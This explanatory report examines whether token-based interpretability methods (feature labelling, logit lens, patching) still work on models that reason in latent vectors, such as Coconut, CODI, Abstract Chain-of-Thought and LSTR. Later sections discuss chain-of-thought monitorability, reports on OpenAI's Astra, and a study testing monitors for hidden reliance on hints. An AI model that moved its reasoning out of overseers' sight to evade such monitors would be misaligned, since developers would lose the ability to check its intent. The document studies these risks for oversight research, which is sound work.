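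Causal importance depends on the outcome being measured. The representation of "Spanish" in the J-space was decisive when the model had to name an author, but it didn't matter for continuing the passage. A small component can also have a large effect if later layers respond strongly to it. In Claude's middle layers, the MLP after each tested layer amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions.

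Patrick Butlin and colleagues, mainly from the non-profit Eleos AI Research, suggest that some of this influence may arise because the lens selects vectors for their effect on later tokens. One would expect such vectors to have large effects inside the model too. Butlin and colleagues also distinguish the J-space from a possible "W-space", which would contain the concepts the model reasons with. The two may overlap only partly, because a vocabulary contains several versions of some words, only fragments of others, and some meaningless tokens.

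Nanda and colleagues found an example in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. Several tokens that translate as "what does this mean" appeared in the Jacobian lens when the model read ambiguous sentences. Suppressing them made the model worse at recognising puns and other wordplay. Nanda suspects that English-language models represent something similar, but their vocabularies have no single token for it. If so, the lens would miss it, and the size of the J-space would partly reflect how the developers divided text into tokens.

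For short reasoning problems in Claude, the evidence favours the second conclusion. Tokens often name the middle step, and changing that word-like part often changes the answer. This supports labelling J-space features by the tokens they promote, preferably using the Jacobian lens. It doesn't support labelling other features this way, including some that steer attention. Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts than the Jacobian lens, but also many more unimportant ones.

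Gurnee and colleagues suggest that word-like representations may have a special role because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If a model has to put its conclusions into words, passing intermediate results in a similar form is convenient. They predict that models that can generate images may develop a visual counterpart to these representations. A model trained to do much of its reasoning in vectors would benefit less from keeping that reasoning close to words, and Nanda warns that its representations could drift away from directions that correspond to language.

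## What the method loses when reasoning steps are vectors instead of words

Every transformer computes in vectors, even when it writes out its reasoning, but models differ in how they carry a result from one reasoning step to the next. Suppose a model with 64 layers is answering a riddle and has computed by layer 40 that the animal is a spider. Later positions can access this result through attention, but only from layer 41 upwards. If the rest of the calculation needs more than the remaining 24 layers, the model has to write a token such as "spider", whose embedding enters at the first layer.

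Any chain of calculations longer than the stack of layers therefore passes through at least one token, which carries very little information. The toy model's final vector (2, 0, 1) gives "ice" a probability of 71% and "snow" 26%. If the model picks "ice", the next position starts from the embedding of "ice", just as it would if the model had been certain. A choice among 50,000 tokens holds less than 16 bits, while the 5,120 numbers in a residual-stream vector of Qwen3.5-27B take up about 82,000 bits at the usual 16 bits each.

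Reasoning in text loses some of the model's information, but it makes features easier to label because every activation corresponds to a readable token and the model has to put its results into words at regular intervals.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the passage with a method called Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. The model doesn't turn its final vector into a token. It uses the vector itself, after the final normalisation, as the starting value of the residual stream at the next position. With three latent steps, the inputs after the question are

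e(start), h_1, h_2, h_3, e(end), e(first word of the answer), …

where e is the embedding of a token, and "start" and "end" are special markers that switch latent reasoning on and off. The vector h_1 is the model's final vector at the start marker, h_2 is its final vector at the position that reads h_1, and so on. Hao and colleagues usually fixed the number of latent steps in advance, which worked about as well as training a classifier to decide when to stop.

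A model can't learn this from ordinary text, which contains no such vectors, so training begins with written reasoning and removes it in stages. For a problem with three written steps, and one latent step in place of each, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | latent step, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | latent step, latent step, step 3, answer |
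| 3 | latent step, latent step, latent step, answer |

The training loss counts errors only on the text that remains after the latent steps. If the model predicts step 3 badly in stage 2, training adjusts how the model computes the two vectors before that step. Hao and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't reward a vector for preserving the step it replaced. A latent step that replaced "5 × 3 = 15" doesn't have to contain "15" in any recognisable form, as long as the model predicts the remaining text correctly. They see this as an advantage, because the model may find a better way to represent the step than human language.

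### CODI

The method that Shen and colleagues describe in *CODI* (2025) also feeds the last vector back as the next input, but it keeps the written reasoning throughout training. One model learns two tasks side by side. As the teacher, it writes out its reasoning before answering. As the student, it answers the same question after a series of latent steps. The training loss is

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_KD

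where α, β and γ set the weight of each part. L_teacher measures errors in the teacher's text and L_student measures errors in the student's. L_KD measures how far the student's activation at one key token is from the teacher's activation at the same token. By that point the teacher has read its written reasoning and the student has only its latent steps, so the student's vectors have to supply whatever the written steps would have supplied.

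According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), this encourages the latent steps to adopt the structure of the written ones. It ties CODI more closely to text than Coconut, but only to the result of the reasoning, because L_KD doesn't match each latent vector with a word. The same study ran both methods on GPT-2, a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B, all small by current standards.

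### Tokens that mean nothing to a reader

A model can also reason in tokens that aren't words. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added reserved tokens to a model's vocabulary, with names such as "A", "F" and "AE", and trained it to reason in those, a method they call Abstract Chain-of-Thought. In one example, the problem is to find the distance from A to B when a car drives there at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. The written version sets up d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4 and solves it in eight steps. The abstract version is a string of 13 tokens that begins "C AE F A BB D", followed by the same answer, 120 km.

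The reserved tokens start with random embeddings, so the model first has to learn to use them. The researchers put the question, the written reasoning, some reserved tokens and the answer in one sequence. The reserved tokens can attend to the written reasoning, but the answer can attend only to the question and the reserved tokens, so anything in the reasoning that helps with the answer has to pass through the vectors at the reserved positions. In the first round the reserved tokens are a random sequence, and in later rounds the model chooses them.

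The researchers then drop the written reasoning and train the model to produce reserved tokens from the question alone. After several rounds of both kinds of training, they switch to reinforcement learning. The model tries several sequences for each question, another model (gpt-oss-20b) scores the responses, and training makes the sequences that lead to better responses more likely. Ramji and colleagues say the model can explore ways of reasoning that differ from the written examples. The trained model matched written reasoning on several tests with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens.

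A labelling pipeline would run on this model unchanged. It would mark the active tokens and give the explainer model passages like "C <<AE>> F A". The obvious label is "the token AE", which could get top scores in simulation and fuzzing even though a reader would learn nothing from it. Because "AE" is exactly the same token each time, someone could still treat the tokens as an unknown language, collect the questions in which "AE" appears, and look for what they share. The vectors in Coconut and CODI may never repeat exactly, so a researcher would first need something like an SAE to find what recurs in them.

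The model uses some reserved tokens far more often than others, in a pattern like that of word frequencies in natural language. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the tokens have come to stand for meaningful concepts. This is weak evidence, because the "words" produced by randomly typing letters and spaces follow a similar pattern.

### What the labelling pipeline has to work with

Suppose an SAE feature is active at the fourth of six latent steps in a Coconut model. The pipeline has no token to mark at that step, so the explainer receives only the question, six positions without words, and the answer. It would receive the same passage for a feature active at the second step. The pipeline could also provide the step number, but a label such as "fourth step of arithmetic problems" would only identify when the feature is active, without describing what the feature represents.

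The explainer will probably write a label anyway, based on the question. Suppose the feature responds to subtraction, and questions about shops usually need a subtraction at the fourth step. The explainer would receive many questions about shops but no text showing the subtraction, so it would write "questions about shops".

The usual scores would do little to catch this mistake. Fuzzing needs marked tokens, and simulation needs tokens to assign activations to. Detection still works, since a scorer can read whole questions and pick the ones that activate the feature, but the label "questions about shops" would score well. The test would show that the label is wrong only if it included shop questions that don't involve subtraction, and a tester who didn't already suspect what the feature does would need some luck to include them.

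Testing a label by writing new text also becomes harder. When SAGE checked whether a feature responds to "won't", GPT-5 only had to write a sentence containing the word. A tester can't write a latent step directly, but can write a question that ought to require, for example, subtraction, and see whether the feature labelled "subtraction" activates. If it doesn't, the label may be wrong, but the model may also have subtracted at a different step or solved the problem another way. Changing one word of the question doesn't isolate the cause either, because it can change every latent vector that follows.

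On the output side, no word follows a latent step, so a researcher can't compare the tokens a feature promotes with what the model writes next. The feature's effect on the answer is also less direct. In a model with 12 layers, a feature in layer 8 is normally four layers away from the next word. At the second of six latent steps, part of its effect passes through more than 40 layers before the answer begins. Promoted tokens could therefore be a poor guide to features in every layer, as they are for early-layer features in ordinary models.

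Published SAEs learn their features from activations on text, so those features may not fit a model's latent steps. At a latent position in Coconut, even the first layer receives a vector that is not the embedding of any token, and training for latent reasoning has also changed the model's weights. If the model uses a direction only in latent steps, an SAE trained on text has no feature for it. The SAE also relies on thresholds to ignore slight overlap between directions, and because it learned those thresholds from text, it may activate the wrong features in latent steps.

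A researcher can check how well the SAE fits latent steps by comparing its reconstruction error on them with its error on text. A much higher error on latent steps would be a good reason to distrust the labels, although a low error wouldn't confirm them. Training a new SAE on latent vectors should improve the fit, but the new features would also need labels, and there would be even less text to label them from.

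### The toy feature at a latent step

The toy feature has encoder direction (1, 0, −0.5) and bias −0.5. It activated at 1.0 on the vector (2, 0, 1), and its promoted tokens suggested the label "cold weather". Suppose (2, 0, 1) occurs at the word "frozen" in a sentence about a lake. The input text then also supports the label.

Suppose also that the model now reasons in vectors and reads the question "Why did the town raise its charges in January?". At a latent step it computes (1.5, 1, 0). The encoder gives

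1 × 1.5 + 0 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.0

so the feature is exactly as active as it was at "frozen". The unembedding gives different results for the two vectors:

| Token | Logit and probability for (2, 0, 1) | Logit and probability for (1.5, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ice | 4.0, 71% | 3.0, 45% |
| snow | 3.0, 26% | 2.75, 35% |
| tax | 0.0, 1% | 2.0, 17% |
| the | 0.4, 2% | 0.5, 4% |

The latent vector may encode the conclusion that icy roads cost the town money, in which case "cold weather" correctly labels one part of a larger thought. It may instead hold ice and tax as two separate explanations, before the model has settled on either. Hao and colleagues argue that Coconut's vectors can hold several possible next steps in this way. Or the vector's first number may have come to mean something else during latent training, such as "an unexpected cost". The feature would then activate only because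 its encoder reads that number, and the label would be wrong.

The same activation and logits are consistent with all three readings. An explainer given only the question might produce a fourth, "local government".

In the ordinary toy model, the third number of the final vector has no effect on anything. When the model feeds that vector back, the third number can affect the first layer, so (1.5, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1, 50) could lead to different answers even though they have the same logits. In real models, a direction seldom has no effect at all on the logits, but some directions affect them much less than others. So the logit lens can miss part of what the last layer passes on in Coconut, though it misses nothing at that layer in an ordinary model.

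### What remains usable

The unembedding can still be applied to the vector at a latent step. Hao and colleagues regard the next-token prediction there as undefined, because the model isn't meant to turn the vector into a word, but they note that one can compute it to study the vector. A feature's promoted tokens depend only on the weights, so the toy feature still promotes "ice" and "snow". However, those tokens may not describe what the feature does at a latent step.

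The question and the answer are also readable text. With Coconut, a researcher can get text for part of the reasoning between them by ending the latent steps early, which makes the model write out the remaining reasoning. This gives evidence of what a latent step leads to, but the step may contain more than the model writes. With CODI, the same model can act as the teacher and write out its reasoning for the same question. That text is a useful hint about the student's intermediate results, provided the student reaches the answer in a similar way.

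Researchers can still remove a feature (ablation) or replace one vector with another (patching) and see how the answer changes, because neither method needs a token at that position.

### Why the labels might get worse

The case for expecting worse labels rests on four premises:

1. The words in a label come from tokens, either those that activate the feature or those that it promotes.
2. When a model writes its reasoning, training rewards the vector at each position for predicting a token, which keeps part of the model's activity close to tokens.
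3. At a latent step there is no token to predict, so this reward is missing.
4. Without it, the model will come to use directions that tokens don't describe.

The opening premise is true of the standard procedures, and the J-space results for Claude support the idea that ordinary training leaves an important part of a model's reasoning close to words. In the toy model, if the next word is "ice", the vector (2, 0, 1) has a loss of 0.35 and (1.5, 1, 0) has a loss of 0.80, so training on text pushes the model towards the first vector, whose meaning is clearer. Coconut applies no loss to its latent steps, so it has no such push. CODI partly replaces this push by comparing the student's activation with that of a teacher that has read words.

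Whether the model will drift away from tokens is much less certain. Training that no longer keeps its vectors close to words doesn't necessarily push them away. Coconut and CODI both start from models trained on human text, whose layers can already process word-like vectors. GPT-2, which Hao and colleagues used, also has the same vectors for its embedding and unembedding. If its final vector points towards "ice" and a little towards "snow", feeding that vector back is rather like feeding in a blend of the two embeddings. The existing layers can probably use this to some extent from the start. The latent steps also have to help the model produce text, which favours a form that later layers can easily turn into words.

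This reply depends on how the model learned to reason. Training could instead reward correct answers regardless of what the latent steps contain, and continue for much longer. The model would then have no written steps to imitate, and training would favour any unfamiliar direction that improved its answers. Abstract Chain-of-Thought partly trains this way, because its reinforcement learning scores only the quality of the response, although it also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

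Training on outcomes can also make written reasoning harder to read. Ramji and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which improved even though its chains of thought mixed several languages. A reader can translate these, but has no similar way to look up the meaning of a vector that has lost its connection to tokens.

Experiments on Coconut and CODI can show whether reasoning vectors stay close to words when training starts from written reasoning. Finding that they do would not show that the same is true of a model trained only on outcomes. But if the vectors have moved away from words even in Coconut and CODI, there is little reason to expect them to stay closer in a model trained only on outcomes.

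Labelling from activating text fails at a latent step, even if the vector clearly means "spider", because the step has no word to read. Labelling from promoted tokens still works there unless the vector has drifted away from directions that tokens describe. Promoted tokens were the worse guide to a feature's input in ordinary models, but they may be the better evidence at latent steps.

### Whether leading models reason this way

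As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have confirmed that a deployed model reasons through vectors as Coconut does. Training is one practical obstacle. A model can process all the tokens of a known text at once, but it must compute latent steps one at a time because each depends on the last. Hao and colleagues needed n + 1 passes through the model to train on an example with n latent steps.

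The closest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, 2026, two days before its release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model's performance but made it reveal less of its thinking. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, and notes that the claim came from an anonymous source. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more calculation per token without more weights. "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in a form that people can't read.

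OpenAI's public response leaves much unclear. According to Hashim, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, but wrote that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that OpenAI researchers also said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. But Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that OpenAI disputes The Information's account and denies that Astra's thinking happens in a hidden layer. OpenAI told her that the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier ones did, but that this was not intentional.

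These statements could all be true if OpenAI objects to how the reports described the effects of looping, and not to the claim that Astra uses it. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later. On December 5, the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer, citing The Information. The public does not know which layers repeat or how often. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 doesn't provide a number, because OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth. The reports concern only OpenAI, so they are not evidence about whether Claude or Gemini uses looping.

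Even if the reports are right, Astra's features would be much easier to label than a Coconut model's. Each repeated pass would take place at a position with a token, and the model would still write a token at the end. The only information missing from the activating text would be which pass a feature was active on. A feature active on the second pass at "bank" and one active on the fourth would both have "bank" marked. Several of the experts Kahn quotes were also less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might follow and take the technique further.

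Researchers worry about reasoning in vectors because developers rely on written reasoning to supervise their models. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that written reasoning lets people look for an intent to misbehave, although some misbehaviour escapes notice. They warn that this way of monitoring models may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their design choices affect it.

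Models may write out less of their reasoning even without a new architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction. This could also make labels less reliable. If a model works out "spider" without writing it, while reading the question mark at the end of a riddle, the activating examples for its spider feature will include passages where the marked token is a question mark. Those passages may never mention a spider, so the explainer has to solve the riddle to find the right label.

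## Experiments on models that feed their own vectors back as input

Several groups have examined small Coconut and CODI models. Most apply the logit lens to the vectors at latent steps, then patch or remove those vectors to see whether the model uses them. On arithmetic problems, the lens often shows the intermediate results a person would write down. On logic puzzles, the latent steps often make no difference to the answer. Almost none of this work uses SAE features, so it tests token-based labels only indirectly. If the whole vector at a latent step points clearly to "16", there is a fair chance that some feature in it does too.

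### Intermediate results in a three-step problem

The most detailed evidence comes from a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. It takes six latent steps and produces seven latent vectors, because the marker that opens latent reasoning yields one as well. The researchers who trained it tested it on 1,000 problems, made by filling 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then every member recruits 2 more. The solution has three steps:

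3 + 5 = 8

8 × 2 = 16

8 + 16 = 24

The logit lens gave a high probability to "8" at the third latent vector and to "16" at the fifth. The two intermediate values appeared at these positions across the templates. The final answer did not appear at any latent step, probably because the written reasoning used in training left out the last calculation. The intermediate values also had high probabilities on problems the model got wrong.

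To see whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers replaced them with averages taken from other prompts. When the other prompts had the same intermediate values, accuracy stayed the same. When the values differed, accuracy fell only for the third and fifth vectors. At the other positions, most of the top tokens had low probabilities and no obvious meaning, and the researchers suggest that those vectors may hold general computations about maths problems. Even replacing the last two vectors with random ones did not lower accuracy.

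The researchers also tried to change the answer in a predictable way. In the example, replacing the fifth vector, which stands for 16, with one that stands for 24 should change the answer to 8 + 24 = 32. The model gave the expected new answer much more often than after a random replacement, but still not very often. The question still implied the old answer, and the model can partly work out the results while reading the question.

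In a final test, they averaged the model's activations on the question over 50 versions of each template, which blurred the specific numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on normal prompts. Vectors from other prompts worked just as well if those prompts had the same intermediate values, but did not help if the values differed. The latent vectors therefore seem to supply little of use beyond the two intermediate values, although the model also needs the question.

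If an SAE feature wrote "16" into the fifth vector, its promoted tokens would label it correctly but would not show that 16 is the number of new recruits, or that the model got it by multiplying.

### Searching for whole solutions

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) automated this kind of reading. They studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, each with six latent steps, on one set of arithmetic problems (GSM8k-Aug) and two sets of logic puzzles (PrOntoQA and ProsQA).

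For the arithmetic problems, a program took the ten highest-scoring tokens at each latent vector and searched them for a complete correct solution. It worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers used in each calculation appeared before the result. One problem was to find the total time needed to solve 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, "30", "40" and "70" were the highest-scoring tokens at three latent vectors, in that order. The tokens "3" and "10" appeared before "30", and "5" and "8" appeared before "40".

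The search found a complete solution for 65% of this model's correct answers. When the program could also take numbers from the question, the figure rose to 93%. For the other three models, it was 65% to 71% with the question's numbers and 8% to 17% without them. The higher figures are probably fairer, because a model doesn't need to copy a number it can still read in the question. They are also easier to reach, since only the intermediate results have to appear at the latent vectors.

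As a baseline, the program searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so ten tokens per vector are not enough to find arbitrary solutions. But solutions to other problems use numbers that mostly don't appear in the question. False solutions that combine the question's own numbers in the wrong way would be a harder baseline to beat.

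When a model answered incorrectly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In these cases the tokens for an incorrect solution were more prominent.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method works without the solution. It treats the highest-scoring whole number at a latent vector as the result of a calculation, and lists the calculations that could have produced it. To test "5 × 8 = 40", it changes the 8 in the question to, say, 9 and checks whether the top number becomes 45. It makes three such changes for each calculation.

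When the Coconut version of GPT-2 answered 460 problems, this method found a full solution for 93% of its correct answers if each calculation had to pass only one of three checks, and for 67% if each had to pass all three. The rates for incorrect answers were up to 62 percentage points lower. This is better evidence than a list of tokens because it shows that the readout changes with the quantity it is supposed to represent.

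The Coconut version of Llama did up to 49 points worse than the Coconut version of GPT-2, while the two CODI models differed by at most 8 points. The Llama version may have made little use of its latent steps, since it solved only 35.7% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 30.1% for a Llama model trained to answer immediately. Its worse result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger Coconut models are harder to interpret.

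For the typical problem, the top ten tokens covered at least 90% of the probability in three of the models, but the CODI version of Llama needed the top 5,000 to cover as much. The short list usually given to an explainer model for labelling would leave out most of those tokens.

The top ten tokens also rarely included symbols such as "+" or "×". In an informal experiment on a CODI model, published on the personal website iter.ca, the correct operations were much more likely than incorrect ones. Both results can be true if the correct symbol outranks the other symbols without reaching the top ten. A feature for subtraction might therefore have no word or symbol for subtraction near the top of its list.

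### Logic puzzles that need no latent steps

A ProsQA puzzle gives statements such as "every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. Hao and colleagues designed these puzzles to require searching through many links, and proposed that Coconut explores several paths at once.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ended the latent reasoning early to test whether this changed the models' answers. On both sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps as with all six. Models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning before their answers settled. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could use the same weights to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent steps. These models' direct answers were as accurate as Coconut's on the puzzles and within 0.4 points of CODI's. The apparent benefit of latent reasoning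 therefore came mostly from training on written solutions.

The results were different for arithmetic. The researchers who ran the three-step experiments made the same comparison on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their model scored 36.7% when it answered directly, 41.6% with latent steps and 42.1% with written reasoning. On commonsense questions, the latent steps gave no benefit.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, confirmed the result for ProsQA on four Coconut models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the latent steps reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point. When they applied the unembedding to GPT-2's latent vectors, the final answer was the leading candidate throughout. In a model that reasoned in text, the leading candidate was the next link in the chain until the last step. Coconut seems to find the answer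 while reading the question and then copy it from one latent vector to the next. A label such as "blicket", taken from one of those vectors, would name the right category but not describe a step of reasoning.

These four models had learned from ordinary text before the latent training. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on a simplified version of the task with only 40 tokens. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with latent steps and 13.8% without them. The model clearly relied on the steps, but removing them must also have disrupted it in some other way, because guessing would give about 50%. Its latent vectors pointed to the correct next link and to other possible ones.

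*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) reports a similar result for a two-layer Coconut model trained from scratch. The model solved nearly all ProsQA puzzles, compared with about 75% for models that wrote out their reasoning or answered directly. At each latent step, its second layer attended to the links leading out of every category reached so far. (Both papers use "superposition" to mean holding several candidates at once, which is not what it means for SAEs.) These results give some support to the proposal that Coconut explores several paths, but only in small models that never learned ordinary language.

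Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested a much larger model, QwQ-32B, with Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training. It feeds back a blend of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. Replacing a blend with its most likely token hardly changed the model's internal vectors: the average cosine similarity between the vectors before and after was 0.996. The researchers conclude that the model quickly reduces the blend to one token. But the average blend was only about as uncertain as a 96% to 4% split between two tokens, so most blends were already close to a single token.

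### Longer calculations

It is hard to tell from ordinary maths problems whether a model carries out a long series of steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) therefore trained small CODI models, with three layers by default, on artificial calculations in which every intermediate value is known:

s_1 = x_1

s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 3, the intermediate value is 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14, and the answer is 14 × 3 + 1 = 43.

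For calculations of this length, the logit lens showed the intermediate value at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. But the answer depended on only the first two. Liang and Pan changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then patched in vectors from the original run. Patching at the marker that opens latent reasoning restored accuracy fully, and patching at the first two latent steps restored it to about 80% and 70%. Patching the later steps had no effect. The token "14" would correctly describe the vector at the sixth step, even though the answer no longer depended on it.

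The model instead read the last input, 3 in this example, directly from the question when it produced the answer, and no latent vector carried it.

With one more step in the calculation, both intermediate values appeared. With four to 31 steps, only the last one or two intermediate values appeared. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with 41, even those disappeared on the longer calculations, and accuracy dropped sharply.

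Liang and Pan attribute the difference to how much information each multiplication loses. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 gives only five possible results (0, 10, 20, 30 and 40), each produced by ten different earlier values. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 merge values in this way, so the model can often work out the answer from the last few inputs and a little information about the earlier ones. When the modulus is 41, a prime number, multiplying by any number from 1 to 40 never merges two values, so every input continues to matter. They found the same pattern in a second task that used arbitrary lookup tables instead of multiplication.

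So an intermediate result may be missing from the readout because the model never computed it, rather than because it is stored in an unreadable form. This may be true of the early values in the long calculations mod 50. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to find a value in a vector, also failed to find those values, which makes it less likely that the logit lens had simply missed them. With mod 41, the model had largely failed to learn the task.

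### Conflicting evidence on whether the vectors matter

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They swapped the reasoning for one question with that for another and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | Written reasoning, before and after the exchange | Coconut, before and after the exchange |
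|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

Exchanging the latent vectors changed 8% to 23% of individual answers but barely affected accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent vectors are uninterpretable placeholders. The result is convincing for these models, but they learned latent reasoning from PrOntoQA, one of the two sets of puzzles that need no latent steps. That training did little to encourage use of the vectors, so the test doesn't contradict the results on arithmetic.

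Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, concluding that latent vectors faithfully encode reasoning steps. Their evidence is a comparison of latent vectors with the vectors that a model produces at the end of each written step. A linear map could turn one into a close match for the other, and the top token from the logit lens matched the written step 38% of the time.

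Their own interventions give weaker support. Removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers. A latent vector and a written step could resemble each other because both depend on the same question, even if the model makes little use of the vector. Small edits chosen to favour the correct answer changed up to 24.1% of answers. These edits show that the vectors can influence the answer, but they may have little to do with the vectors' normal role.

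*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* helps explain the disagreement because it applies one test to two kinds of task. The researchers set one latent vector at a time to zero in their Coconut and CODI models. On arithmetic, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models, and the effect varied by step. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effects were smaller in stronger models, which can probably work out more of the answer while reading the question. An all-zero vector is an unusual input, so some of the changes may come from disruption rather than lost information.

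The same study found that changing one latent step often affected a much later step more than the next one. In written reasoning, most of a step's influence was on the step right after it. A label that describes a feature's effect on the next latent step could therefore miss the feature's main effect.

Different readouts can also give different results for the same vector. For yes-or-no questions on which a model's answer varied from run to run, the researchers estimated the support for each answer at every latent step. When they scored the two answers with a fixed answer template, the model seemed to have chosen early, but when they used a separate prompt designed to read the vector, both answers kept substantial support until the last step.

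### Using the readouts as a monitor

Token readouts might be useful even if they are incomplete. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether the readouts reveal that a model took its answer from a hint. They added a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020" to each question. The hint was always correct. They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave the correct answer with the hint but a different answer without it.

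The researchers used two models based on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT, a version of CODI that also trains a decoder to reconstruct each written step from the matching latent vector. Neither model used hints much at first, so the researchers trained both to use them. They then trained another language model to detect reliance on the hint from either logit lens tokens or the SIM-CoT decoder's text.

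These readouts made up for the missing written reasoning on maths problems but not on commonsense questions, where a classifier that read the model's activations at the answer was more reliable. Ferreira and colleagues relate this difference to how much an answer restricts the reasoning that could lead to it. If the latent vectors point to 30 and 40 but the model answers 1020, the mismatch is suspicious. A mismatch is harder to see on commonsense questions because many different arguments can support the same answer. The monitor had also learned from examples with known outcomes, and may have used patterns in the tokens that a person couldn't interpret.

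### LSTR: sparse features as part of the reasoning

One project does have features at latent steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, built a model called LSTR (Latent Sparse Transcoder Reasoning), in which sparse features help to compute each latent vector. An ordinary SAE only describes a model's activations, but in LSTR the features are part of the model:

s_t = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (h_t − μ) + b_enc))

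z_(t+1) = W_skip h_t + W_dec s_t + b_dec

Here h_t is the final vector at latent step t, μ is an average vector, and s_t holds the feature activations. The result, z_(t+1), is the input to the next latent step. It combines the active features with a second path that applies a single matrix, W_skip, to the whole vector. The main model is based on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and has 32,768 features, with up to 128 active at each step.

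LSTR ties its latent vectors to words more closely than Coconut or CODI does. Training divides the written reasoning into groups of r tokens and trains each latent vector to match the sum of a group's token embeddings, divided by √r. If r is 2 and a group consists of "5" and "×", the target before standardisation is (e(5) + e(×)) / √2. The model also has to predict a randomly chosen token from the group. Token-based labels should therefore work better in LSTR than in most latent reasoning.

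Wang and colleagues name a feature by finding the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to it. This resembles vocabulary projection but uses the embedding instead of the unembedding, which is reasonable for features that contribute to the next step's input. They call the method a "weak semantic probe" and use the names only to make a diagram readable. In their illustrated example, changing one early feature altered the later steps and the final answer. They leave systematic labelling to future work.

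Their main test removes the most active features at every latent step and measures accuracy on GSM8K-Aug. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| Features removed per step | Most active features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −11.8 | −0.7 |
| 5 | −15.1 | −2.0 |
| 10 | −16.5 | −0.7 |

The model depends on its most active features. The test does not show whether their labels are accurate, because removing a feature has the same effect whatever its label. The gap between the columns does not show that the top features have a special meaning either, since they also add the most to the vector.

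For comparison, the researchers removed the ten largest numbers from each latent vector of CoLaR, a similar model without sparse features, and accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. They take this to mean that CoLaR spreads its computation more widely. But the two tests are not equivalent, because removing one of LSTR's features can change every number in the vector, not just one.

Removing all the sparse features at once reduced LSTR's accuracy from 40.2% to 35.2%, a smaller loss than removing three of them caused. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, or the features may partly cancel out, so that removing only the strongest leaves an unbalanced vector. Without the W_skip path, accuracy was 0.3%. Most of what LSTR passes from step to step therefore goes through W_skip, a matrix that has no features to label, so even perfect labels would describe only part of the model's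 reasoning.

### What nobody has tested

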